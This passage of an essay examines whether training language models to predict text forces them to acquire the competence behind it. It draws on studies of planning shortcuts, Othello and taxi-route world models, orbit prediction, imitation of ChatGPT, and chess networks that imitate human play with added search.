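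What a writer wanted but left no trace of in the text belongs to the entropy. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, ask how well any system can recover a speaker's intended meaning M from an utterance U without the context C in which the speaker produced it. They split the remaining uncertainty as follows:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

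The term H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity left for a listener who shares the speaker's situation, and I(M; C | U) is the ambiguity that only the situation can resolve. From this, the paper derives an upper limit on the chance of recovering the meaning, which holds even for a perfect learner with infinite text. Suppose a builder shouts "Slab!" and could equally mean any of eight things, but anyone who could see the site would know which. The limit is then one in eight.

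The limit is tighter for a shout than for a long document. In Cheng and Cotterell's model, the context includes the earlier conversation, which a language model usually has. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) also reports that six models from four families represent what a message's sender wants even when the message doesn't state it, and that they do so from pretraining on. The models don't reliably act on this. For example, when someone shares their first finished creative project, they suggest improvements by default. Even so, text often contains enough clues for models to infer a writer's intention. Where it doesn't, missing the intention adds no loss that a better model could have avoided.

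### The detective novel

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever gave Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, an example of what accurate prediction can require. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after the launch of GPT-4. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever describes a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit, and the reader has to predict the name. Sutskever used the example as an analogy for a claim he also made to Patel, that predicting well means understanding.

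To use made-up but reasonable numbers, if the novel has 100,000 tokens and the average loss is 3 bits per token, the loss on the whole book is 300,000 bits. With eight equally likely suspects, a model that can't solve the case loses log₂ 8 = 3 bits on the murderer's name, and a model that is certain of the right answer loses nothing. Solving the murder therefore reduces the total loss by 0.001 per cent. Even this is a high estimate, since a model that has learned that the first person arrested is rarely guilty may already have ruled out half the suspects, in which case solving the murder reduces the loss by only 2 bits.

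The same book has a thirteen-digit ISBN on its copyright page, and a simple formula gives the last digit from the other twelve. A model that can apply the formula saves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits over one that guesses the digit at random, so learning to compute this check digit lowers the loss slightly more than learning to solve the murder.

Predicting some texts requires understanding much more often than predicting a novel does. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) takes a proof from Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry* and removes a symbol. A mathematician can tell from the paragraph that the symbol almost certainly stands for a point, but not which point. A reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be nearly certain which point it is. If there were four candidates, this knowledge would reduce the loss on that symbol by 2 bits. If such a symbol appeared every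 200 tokens, the reduction would be about 0.3 per cent of a loss of 3 bits per token, which is still small but 300 times the murderer's share.

Branwen's claim that the last bits are the deepest partly answers this worry, since it implies that a tiny improvement late in training may reflect a large gain in understanding. But the claim holds only if the easier improvements run out first. An internet-sized corpus contains so many check digits, shipping addresses and facts about minor footballers that a model can go on learning them for a very long time.

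A better reply is that one ability can help predict millions of texts. Working out who knew what, and who had a reason to lie, helps with court judgments, accident reports and office emails as well as mysteries. In a mystery, it also helps long before the last page. If it saved a tenth of a bit on one token in fifty, it would save 200 bits over the novel, far more than predicting the culprit's name would save.

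The network also needs to store an ability only once. Across a million mysteries, predicting the culprits' names could save 3 million bits. If a method for solving them took up a million bits of the network's weights, or 125 kilobytes, it would save three times as many bits as it used. Memorising the culprits would take about 3 bits per book, which cancels the saving, and wouldn't help with the next book. But nobody knows how large such a method would be, and training follows the slope of the average loss on batches of text rather than comparing total savings with storage. A gain of 3 bits in 300,000 is easily obscured by the noise in that average. An ability that helps a little almost everywhere is therefore much more likely to emerge than one that helps only on the last page.

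### What the true text gives away

During training, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, even when its own earlier predictions were wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the writer is an expert, the model therefore has all of the expert's earlier steps when it predicts the next one, and those steps often reveal the plan.

Suppose a strategist writes a long memo after choosing one of eight plans. A model has no idea which she will choose, but it knows what a memo for each plan would look like. It can start by giving the eight plans equal weight and shift the weight as the memo goes on. If pₖ(x) is the probability of the whole memo x under plan k, and j is the plan she chose, then

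−log₂ Σₖ (1/8) pₖ(x) ≤ −log₂ pⱼ(x) + 3

because the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. However long the memo is, the model loses at most 3 bits more than a model that knew the plan from the start. It still has to know how people carry out each plan, which may take plenty of skill. But choosing well between the plans, where a strategist's judgement probably matters most, is worth no more than the murderer's name.

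When the model writes its own memo, it has no strategist to follow and has to choose a plan itself. Training may have given it very little practice at that.

### A planning task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task to isolate this problem. It uses a graph in which several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes, lead out from a central start node. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then names the start and the goal, which is the node at the far end of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal.

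For example, the start might be 7 and the goal 31. One arm has the links 7→40, 40→18 and 18→31, and the other has 7→22, 22→5 and 5→63. The right answer is 7, 40, 18, 31. The easy way to find it is to work backwards. The link to 31 comes from 18, the link to 18 from 40, and the link to 40 from the start.

During training, the model has an easier way to predict most of the answer. When it has to predict 18, it has already seen the correct 40, so it only needs to find the link that begins with 40. It can then predict 31 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's face. The cheat doesn't work for the 40, because two links begin with 7.

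Once the model has learned the trick, it can learn nothing more from the later nodes. It has to learn the whole backward search from the 40 alone, and that search consists of several lookups, each of which depends on the one before. If the model gets one lookup wrong, its prediction is no better than chance, so learning part of the method doesn't reduce its loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the length of the arm. For this model, planning is like breaking the cipher in encrypted rock-paper-scissors, where a slightly better understanding doesn't help.

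The researchers trained three models: a small transformer starting from scratch, a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. They trained each one on up to 200,000 graphs until it got every training example right. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than chance, finding the right path about one time in five when there were five arms. When the researchers chose the first step at random, the model nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

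With five arms and an answer of five nodes, a model that divides its probability evenly between the arms and gets everything else right has a total loss of 2.3 bits on the answer. Its top guess is right for 84 per cent of the nodes on average, but it finds the complete path only 20 per cent of the time. Since the prompt determines the answer, the entropy is zero and all 2.3 bits are error. The loss here penalises the missing ability to plan, as the argument implies it should, but training still fails to produce that ability.

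A more familiar criticism of next-token prediction is that small mistakes add up. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains at least one mistake 87 per cent of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this criticism concerns only a model's ability to carry out a plan as it writes. The model may still have learned to predict very well, in which case a program that checks its work and backs up after mistakes might recover the plan. Such a program would not help in the path-finding task, because the model has not learned a plan there.

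When the models instead learned to write the path backwards, from goal to start, even those trained from scratch could solve the task, so the networks were capable of the necessary lookups. In another version, the researchers replaced the true answer in the input with dummy tokens, so the model had to predict all the nodes from the graph alone. Most models could not learn even the training examples this way, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to solve new examples too. These models learned the nodes near the goal first and then worked back to the start.

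Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with fiction. A novelist may decide on a character's backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book, and a model that always sees the true opening never has to make that decision. They expect such a model to write arbitrary conflicts followed by contrived resolutions. They didn't test this prediction or any very large models.

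Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the broader claim unfounded, or at least extremely limited. In the paper's experiments, small transformers still failed at the original task, even on nine-node graphs with a constant supply of new examples. But minor changes made the task learnable with ordinary next-token training, such as listing each arm's links in order, still mixed in with the other arms' links, or hiding or replacing some of the true answer tokens during training. A model that can't see the previous node has to follow two or three links back from the goal, which is part of the search it needs for the first step.

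Frydenlund thinks the models fail because the task gives them no such intermediate problems to learn from. Some changes make the task learnable without preventing the shortcut, so the shortcut alone does not cause the failure. But none of the methods works well as graphs get larger. Frydenlund notes that Saparov and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2025 with other kinds of graphs, and concluded that transformers struggle to learn to search.

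The task is a counterexample to the idea that a model will acquire any ability that would lower its loss. It is weaker evidence about ordinary text, which contains planning problems of every length and often explains how somebody solved them. Bachmann and Nagarajan mention that a model might find the right method if it had encountered similar problems before. On the other side, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, try to explain mathematically why models trained to predict the next word appear to write coherent documents.

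### People against small models

If low loss mainly reflected human competence, people should be good at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this with two online games. In one, 60 people guessed each token in passages from the web before seeing it. They got 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses right, while GPT-3 got 56 per cent right on the same passages. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by today's standards, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

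Models are trained to assign probabilities rather than make a single best guess, so the other game asked players for probabilities. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens, so each of the 54 players saw two candidates, the real next token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. They then said how likely each was to be right. The researchers used these answers to estimate the players' loss, which was higher than the small GPT-2's.

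The estimate is rough because players could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities. Unfamiliar tokens also lowered players' scores in the guessing game, and the gap narrowed considerably when only whole-word tokens were counted. The guessing game is still the more convincing of the two experiments, because the gap was so large and the task was so easy to understand.

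These people could write coherent English much better than GPT-2 could. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good way to continue, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Knowing an enormous number of names and facts also helps with prediction. So some of what lowers the loss is not human competence, or at least not the kind people use when they write. Being competent at something also doesn't make one good at predicting text about it. For example, a grandmaster who can't believe that anyone would fall for a trap won't predict the move of a player who does.

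The result is evidence against Branwen's account, in which people had a lower loss than the models of 2020 and the remaining gap came from failures of reasoning. If people have a higher loss than a small GPT-2, their better reasoning doesn't give them a lower loss overall, though it may still help them on particular tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues note that some people still did better than the models of the time on some narrow sets of problems, such as competition mathematics.

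### Equal loss and unequal ability

A model that has learned the check-digit formula and a model that can solve the murder will have almost exactly the same loss on the detective novel. One also can't tell from a lower average loss which abilities a model has gained. Shlegeris and colleagues measured three models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters on text held out from training. From the smallest to the largest, the loss fell from about 4.9 to 3.6 bits per token, and the share of correct top guesses rose from 48 to 58 per cent. Predicting the murderer's name lowers the average loss by 0.00003 bits per token, which is thousands of times smaller than the uncertainty in each of those loss figures. One would have to give a model mysteries to find out whether it can solve them, because its average loss would hardly show the difference.

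The same problem arises when someone uses a model's predictions to make decisions. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, a theoretical paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, considers a decision maker whose opponent may choose events strategically. A model that predicts typical data well can lead to poor decisions for such a decision maker. But the paper shows that if the model can use the whole history, a negligible change to its predictions is enough to make regret low, where regret is how much worse the decisions turn out than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Two models could therefore be nearly indistinguishable as predictors while one leads to much better decisions against such an opponent.

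A system can also be very good at predicting text and very bad at generating plausible text, as *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* argues. The path-finding models are a small example. They predict almost every step correctly when given the true path so far, but when they have to find the path themselves, they choose the first step at random and, if it is wrong, follow that arm to its end with high confidence.

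## The objection that predictors learn surface statistics

Models with equal loss can differ in ability, so it matters a lot which kind training tends to produce. Critics of the requirement claim expect the less able kind. They think there is nearly always an easier way to reach low loss on skilled people's text than learning the skill itself, and that a network will learn the easier way.

### Form without meaning

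The best-known version of the objection is the octopus story in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and even when A describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send the kind of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and nothing in B's old messages helps.

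Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to convey with them, which is usually something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on words cannot learn meaning, and better predictions can't refute that. The requirement claim is about ability, so the part of their story that matters here is that the octopus predicts well until the subject changes. How far this applies to language models depends on what they have read. Unlike the octopus, which has seen only two people's chat, they have read survival manuals and hunters' accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 and got no useful answer, but today's chatbots answer it sensibly. A critic can reply that the training text now covers bears, and that the test should use a subject it doesn't cover.

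Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the objection its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Most of that paper is about problems with large models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their unchecked training text. One passage describes a language model as a parrot that strings together pieces of its training text according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning, so any sense in the result comes from the reader. The paper reports no experiment on what networks represent.

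The objection also has an empirical version that doesn't depend on the question of meaning. A network might learn many local rules, each of which fits competent text in some situations, and fail wherever none of them applies. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a game that shows how little such a network might need to learn. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of all positions, because columns are rarely full. If the players choose columns at random, the program's probabilities are also exactly right until the first column fills up, so ignoring the board adds almost nothing to its loss.

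### A board inside the network

In real Othello, a predictor loses accuracy if it ignores the board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and an older one of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and a list of moves doesn't include those colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network with eight layers on lists of moves from Othello games. Its input consisted of 60 possible tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, with no rules or picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 tournament games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the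 second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set. A network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then tested whether the network's internal activity represented the board. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from that activity. In the best layer, the probe got a square wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when they used the same method on an untrained network.

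A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions differed from those legal moves by 2.68 moves on average without the change and by 0.12 with it. The change worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. Games in the training data could not have included those positions, so this is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from something like a board.

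Later studies confirmed the finding. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board is much easier to read if one labels each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven represent the board in similar ways.

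Adam Karvonen and others studied the network's individual neurons in the blog post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) and found that it works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row are occupied, a rule might mark those two discs as flipped. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models similarly in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found many neurons that each respond to some pattern in the numbers, such as a number in a certain range, and that together usually pick out the right answer, but they found no general procedure for adding.

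Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains networks on several versions of the game with conflicting rules, reports that recent work has converged on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. By this definition, Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, has a world model even if a collection of small rules computes it. Researchers still dispute how much of the state such rules recover and how reliable they are.

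The evidence on that question is mixed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues further trained an Othello network to write out the board. The network often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were often exactly those on the true one. They concluded that it had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. But the paper also has results that favour the other side. A transformer trained to answer which colour had more discs was right 95.6 per cent of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4 per cent if it hadn't. The count doesn't affect which moves are legal, so move prediction had taught the network something its task didn't strictly require.

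### Good routes and bad maps

Othello-GPT's best version learned from random play, so it shows that a predictor can learn the rules of a world but is not evidence about skill in it. The study of Manhattan taxi routes by Vafa and colleagues is more relevant to skill, because one can compare skilled and aimless behaviour on the same streets.

Their networks received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far ("north, north-east, east"), and learned to predict the next turn. Some learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, and some from random walks. A network trained on shortest routes could produce routes between pairs of places that had not been paired in its training data, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible.

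The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability, always leaving a way to reach the destination. An average route in the shortest-route data has just under 40 turns, so at a detour rate of 1 per cent about two thirds of routes contain no detour. The network completed 66 per cent of its routes at that rate, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail. At a rate of 10 per cent it completed 6 per cent. The network trained on random walks did far better, but the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that even this network was very far from having recovered the street map.

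Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they examined the inside of the random-walk network and found a pattern of activity for almost every intersection. When they replaced the pattern for the network's current position with the one for a place next to the destination, the network's next turn was correct for the new place in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit. They also found an internal compass that gives the direction of the destination. When they disabled it, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

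According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but loses track of its position on it. The patterns for some 4,500 intersections overlap, so a weak signal for one can activate the pattern for another. This happens mostly when the network has made many turns and is still far from its goal, which is common in the tests but almost never occurred in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position at every step, the success rate in their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Losing track of position therefore explains part of the failure, but clearly not all of it.

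But their measurements of the other two networks support the critics. In the table, the detour columns give the percentage of routes that Vafa and colleagues found to be valid, and the last column gives the percentage of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the network's activity at least nine times in ten.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours | Intersections identified |
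|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 12.7 |
| Shortest, with noise | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 51 | 99.6 |

The networks trained on efficient routes had a sense of direction but hardly any map of the city. In a city that is largely a grid, a sense of direction and a memory of common routes presumably help a lot. The networks imitated competent drivers almost perfectly, but they weren't competent themselves if competence means reaching goals in new situations.

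That result counts against the requirement claim. The likely reason for it is that efficient drivers never make a wrong turn, so their routes contain no information about how to recover from one. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on tournament games failed as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced moves on it, while the one trained on random games continued almost perfectly. In both cases there was also more random data, with 4.7 billion tokens of random walks compared with 120 million of shortest routes. But a network as large as the random-walk network still failed after training on 1.7 billion tokens of noisy shortest routes, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation.

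Internet text is in some ways more like the random walks, because it contains beginners' questions, corrections, failed projects and arguments about what went wrong, along with polished expert work. A model trained only on the polished work might well resemble the network trained on shortest routes.

The design of the network matters too. Teoh and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that making networks deeper substantially improved their performance on this task, while making them wider hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues tested a deep, narrow network trained only to predict the next token of random walks. It succeeded in 77.5 per cent of detour rides, compared with 63.1 per cent for the much larger network from 2024.

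### Predicting orbits without gravity

A predictor can also go wrong in the opposite way, by finding a method that is excellent for prediction and useless for anything else. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then trained it further to give the gravitational force on a planet, using a small sample of true values. In the simulation, Newton's law determines the force:

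F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The network's answers were poor. A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different formula for each group of solar systems, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method given the planets' true positions, speeds and masses, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

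The researchers also gave a small version of the test to three reasoning models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models saw 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the test measured whether they would recognise the law without a hint, which is harder than applying it. The models are more than a year old, and the test was far too small to support conclusions about their successors.

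In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the original failure. One problem was that the 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. They gave their network ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make it robust. It predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens.

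Even so, a network that could see the last 100 positions worked more with the shape of the elliptical orbit than with forces. Its internal activity encoded the shape almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues let a network see only the last two positions, the result reversed, and the R² for the force reached 0.999. They call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian, since Kepler described the shape of orbits and Newton explained it.

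The Keplerian network represented the force that produced the data less accurately, but it made better predictions because fitting a curve through 100 points averages out the noise. It achieved low loss without modelling that force, though an ellipse is hardly a surface statistic, since Kepler took years to find it. The fitted ellipse would be no use if a second star passed close by. The requirement claim depends on the assumption that a network can't predict planners' text comparably well without learning to plan.

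### Style and wording in language models

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, was for several years the standard evidence from actual language models against the requirement claim. They further trained open models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the new models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned to sound confident and well organised, but on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving they had hardly moved closer to ChatGPT, except on kinds of task that were common in their training answers.

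That experiment trained a weak model on a small amount of additional text, and there is no evidence that the model reached a low loss on the facts and calculations in ChatGPT's answers. It therefore shows that style is the easiest part of expert text to learn, which supporters of the argument also believe. Gudibande and colleagues recommended building better base models. But later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 answers from its reasoning model R1, most of them with the reasoning written out, and the smaller models became much better at competition mathematics. A finished answer leaves out most of the reasoning that produced it, so training on that reasoning as well probably makes a large difference.

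In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that a language model would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with a fixed procedure, where probability should be irrelevant. One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages that were ordinary sentences and only 13 per cent of those made up of unlikely sequences of words.

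One would expect this from a model that decodes part of the message and guesses the rest. Guessing can be reasonable, since people do the same when reading bad handwriting, and it improves an unreliable decoder's average result. But it means that a high score on ordinary sentences overstates how well GPT-4 could decode.

The following year McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better, but it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it also needed fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. Both GPT-4 and o1 are now old. A current model that can run code could write a decoder that works equally well on any message, though the pattern may persist in tasks for which no such program exists.

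A 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues tested language models on logic puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. The researchers also gave it pairs of clue sets that left the same arrangements open, and asked which further clues were possible. The right answers are the same for both sets, but GPT-4's answers often differed, and it scored 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other models scored between 0.08 (the larger Llama 2) and 0.53 (the largest Qwen 1.5).

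These scores may exaggerate the network's confusion. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination further away in the taxi version of the test, the longer journeys caused errors that lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17. In nearly every case, the network still identified the two routes as having led to the same intersection.

### Cases where the shortcut and the method disagree

Supporters of the requirement claim can extend Branwen's point about memorised arithmetic to rules of thumb, which also become less efficient than a general method when the data is varied enough. The difference between the taxi networks fits this argument well. A network isn't guaranteed to learn the general method, though, since the path-finding models ended up with a shortcut that left them with an avoidable loss.

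Supporters can also accept that networks are bags of heuristics but deny that this matters. The random-play version of Othello-GPT seems to be one, yet its top move is illegal only once in 10,000 predictions. Rules of thumb good enough to run a company or a fraud would matter just as much to competitors and victims if no neat theory lay behind them. People rely on such rules too. Reno, Nevada, is west of San Diego, California, but most people say it is east, because Nevada is east of California. The psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe described this error in 1978, and people who make it travel between cities without difficulty.

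Both replies make the dispute one about the range of cases a model can handle. Testing a model on new cases where the shortcut and the real method give different answers would distinguish the two views. Ordinary tests on unseen text don't, because the shortcut and the real method mostly agree there, which is also why the shortcut lowered the loss.

A model might predict the programmer's date function from her plan or merely from the library that the file loads. To find out which, one could test the model on a program that loads the library but doesn't need dates, and on another that needs dates but doesn't load the library. A model that relies on the library will predict the function only in the first program, while a model that infers what each program is for will predict it only in the second. Tests with forced detours, impossible Othello boards and unlikely messages in cipher also use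 cases where the two kinds of model would make different predictions.

Such a test rules out only the shortcut its designer thought of. A model that passes may be using a different one, and with training sets the size of the internet, it is hard to be sure that a case is new. The random-walk network failed many detours even though it had a good map, so a failed test establishes a limit on what the system can do, but not that it lacks the relevant knowledge. The limit is the relevant finding for the argument about competence.

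### From competent agent to world model

A theorem published in 2025 can look as if it settles the matter in favour of the requirement claim. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can reach a sufficiently varied set of goals, including goals that take several steps, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The environment in the proof is one that the agent can observe completely, and in which the present state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what happens next. *World Models in Pieces* (2026), a follow-up, writes the standard of competence like this:

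P(τ ⊨ ψ | π, s₀) ≥ (1 − δ) max P(τ ⊨ ψ | π, s₀)

The left side is the probability that an agent with policy π, starting in state s₀, brings about a course of events τ that satisfies the goal ψ. The maximum on the right is the highest probability that any policy could achieve. If δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent.

The proof recovers the predictive model from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 70 per cent of the time. The agent must press button A or button B and then pull the lever ten times. If it pressed A, it succeeds when the gate opens at most k times, and if it pressed B, it succeeds when the gate opens more than k times. B is the better choice when k = 6, with a 65 per cent chance of success, and A is better when k = 7, with 62 per cent. An ideal agent therefore switches from B to A as k rises from 6 to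 7, and an observer can infer from this switch that the gate opens about 70 per cent of the time. A less than ideal agent switches less precisely, which makes the estimate rougher.

So the theorem is that competence implies a predictive model, which is the converse of the requirement claim that prediction implies competence. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly what the board will look like after any move, but still has nearly all the skill of the game to acquire. Similarly, the number 0.7 is all an agent needs to know about the gate, but choosing a button well requires a further calculation that compares A with B.

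The theorem implies that a system without an accurate model of its environment must fail at some of the goals in the set. The taxi network trained on shortest routes is consistent with this. It looked like an excellent navigator as long as its only goal was to drive between two places undisturbed.

The follow-up, *World Models in Pieces*, drops the assumption that an agent is equally good at everything, which no real agent is. It examines what one can conclude about particular parts of the environment from an agent's success at goals that depend on them. This fits language models better, since their abilities are very uneven, but the inference still begins with demonstrated success at reaching goals.

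A model that predicts people's writing also has to predict their choices, and the theorem doesn't show whether predicting those choices requires the ability to choose well.

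## Tests with models trained to predict expert game play

Board games are useful for testing whether predicting choices requires the ability to choose well. They let researchers measure prediction and competence separately, which is much harder with prose. Strong chess players plan, and the record of a game lists every move they made. Researchers can count how often the move a network considers most probable is the one the player made, then let the network play and see how often it wins.

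Playing strength has a standard scale, the Elo rating. A player's expected score against an opponent, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

where R is the player's rating and R′ the opponent's. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. Most of the ratings below come from the website Lichess, where 2500 puts a player in about the top half per cent. Ratings earned against different groups of opponents aren't comparable.

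McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested the usual way of making chess programs more human, limiting how far ahead they search, by comparing the programs' predicted moves with the moves people actually played. The weakened programs were easier to beat but still didn't predict people well. One version of the engine Stockfish played far better than the people whose moves it was supposed to predict. The researchers then trained networks called Maia on human games. Later studies leave out positions that would distort the score. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces Maia-3, excludes from its test set opening moves, which are easy to memorise, and moves made in the last 30 seconds on a player's clock, which are erratic.

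What a network learns to predict also matters. Predicting human moves is like predicting prose, since both are an agent's output. Some of the best-known chess networks instead learn from an engine's evaluations, which is more like having a teacher mark every possible move.

### Imitating strong players

A perfect predictor of strong players could match their strength by sampling moves from its predicted probabilities. If a real network choosing moves this way plays worse than they do, its predictions must contain errors, but those errors may be small.

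Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, examined three Maia chess networks, each trained on roughly 10 million Lichess games between players in a narrow rating range. The network for players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2 per cent of their moves, but its record on Lichess suggests that it plays below their level in all but the fastest games, where people have little time to plan. Jacob and colleagues estimated the gap at hundreds of Elo points. In Go, networks trained only to imitate top players had not got past the middle of the expert range on public servers.

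The researchers then added a search. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries out one line of play at a time. At each position along the line, it chooses the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c τ(a) √(Σ N(b)) / (N(a) + 1)

Q(a) is how well move a has turned out in the lines tried so far, τ(a) is the probability that the imitating network gives it, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum runs over all the moves b in that position. The constant c sets how much weight the network's predictions of human play get relative to the search's results. After 50 trials, the new prediction for each move is the share of trials that went to it.

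Suppose a bishop can take a pawn, and players nearly always make captures that look like this one, but this one loses the queen three moves later. The imitating network gives the capture a high probability because it resembles the others. Searching ahead reveals the loss and shifts most of the probability to another move, probably the one a strong player chose.

With c set to 2, search raised the match rate of the 1900 network from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. With c set to 0.5, which gives human habit less weight, the rate fell to 52.4 per cent, lower than without search. The largest gain was 0.5 percentage points for players rated 1500 and 0.2 for those rated 1100, which fits the idea that stronger players plan more. For Go, the researchers trained a network on about 73,000 professional games, and search raised its match rate from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. Search also reduced the prediction loss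 in both games, after the researchers adjusted how they converted its results into probabilities.

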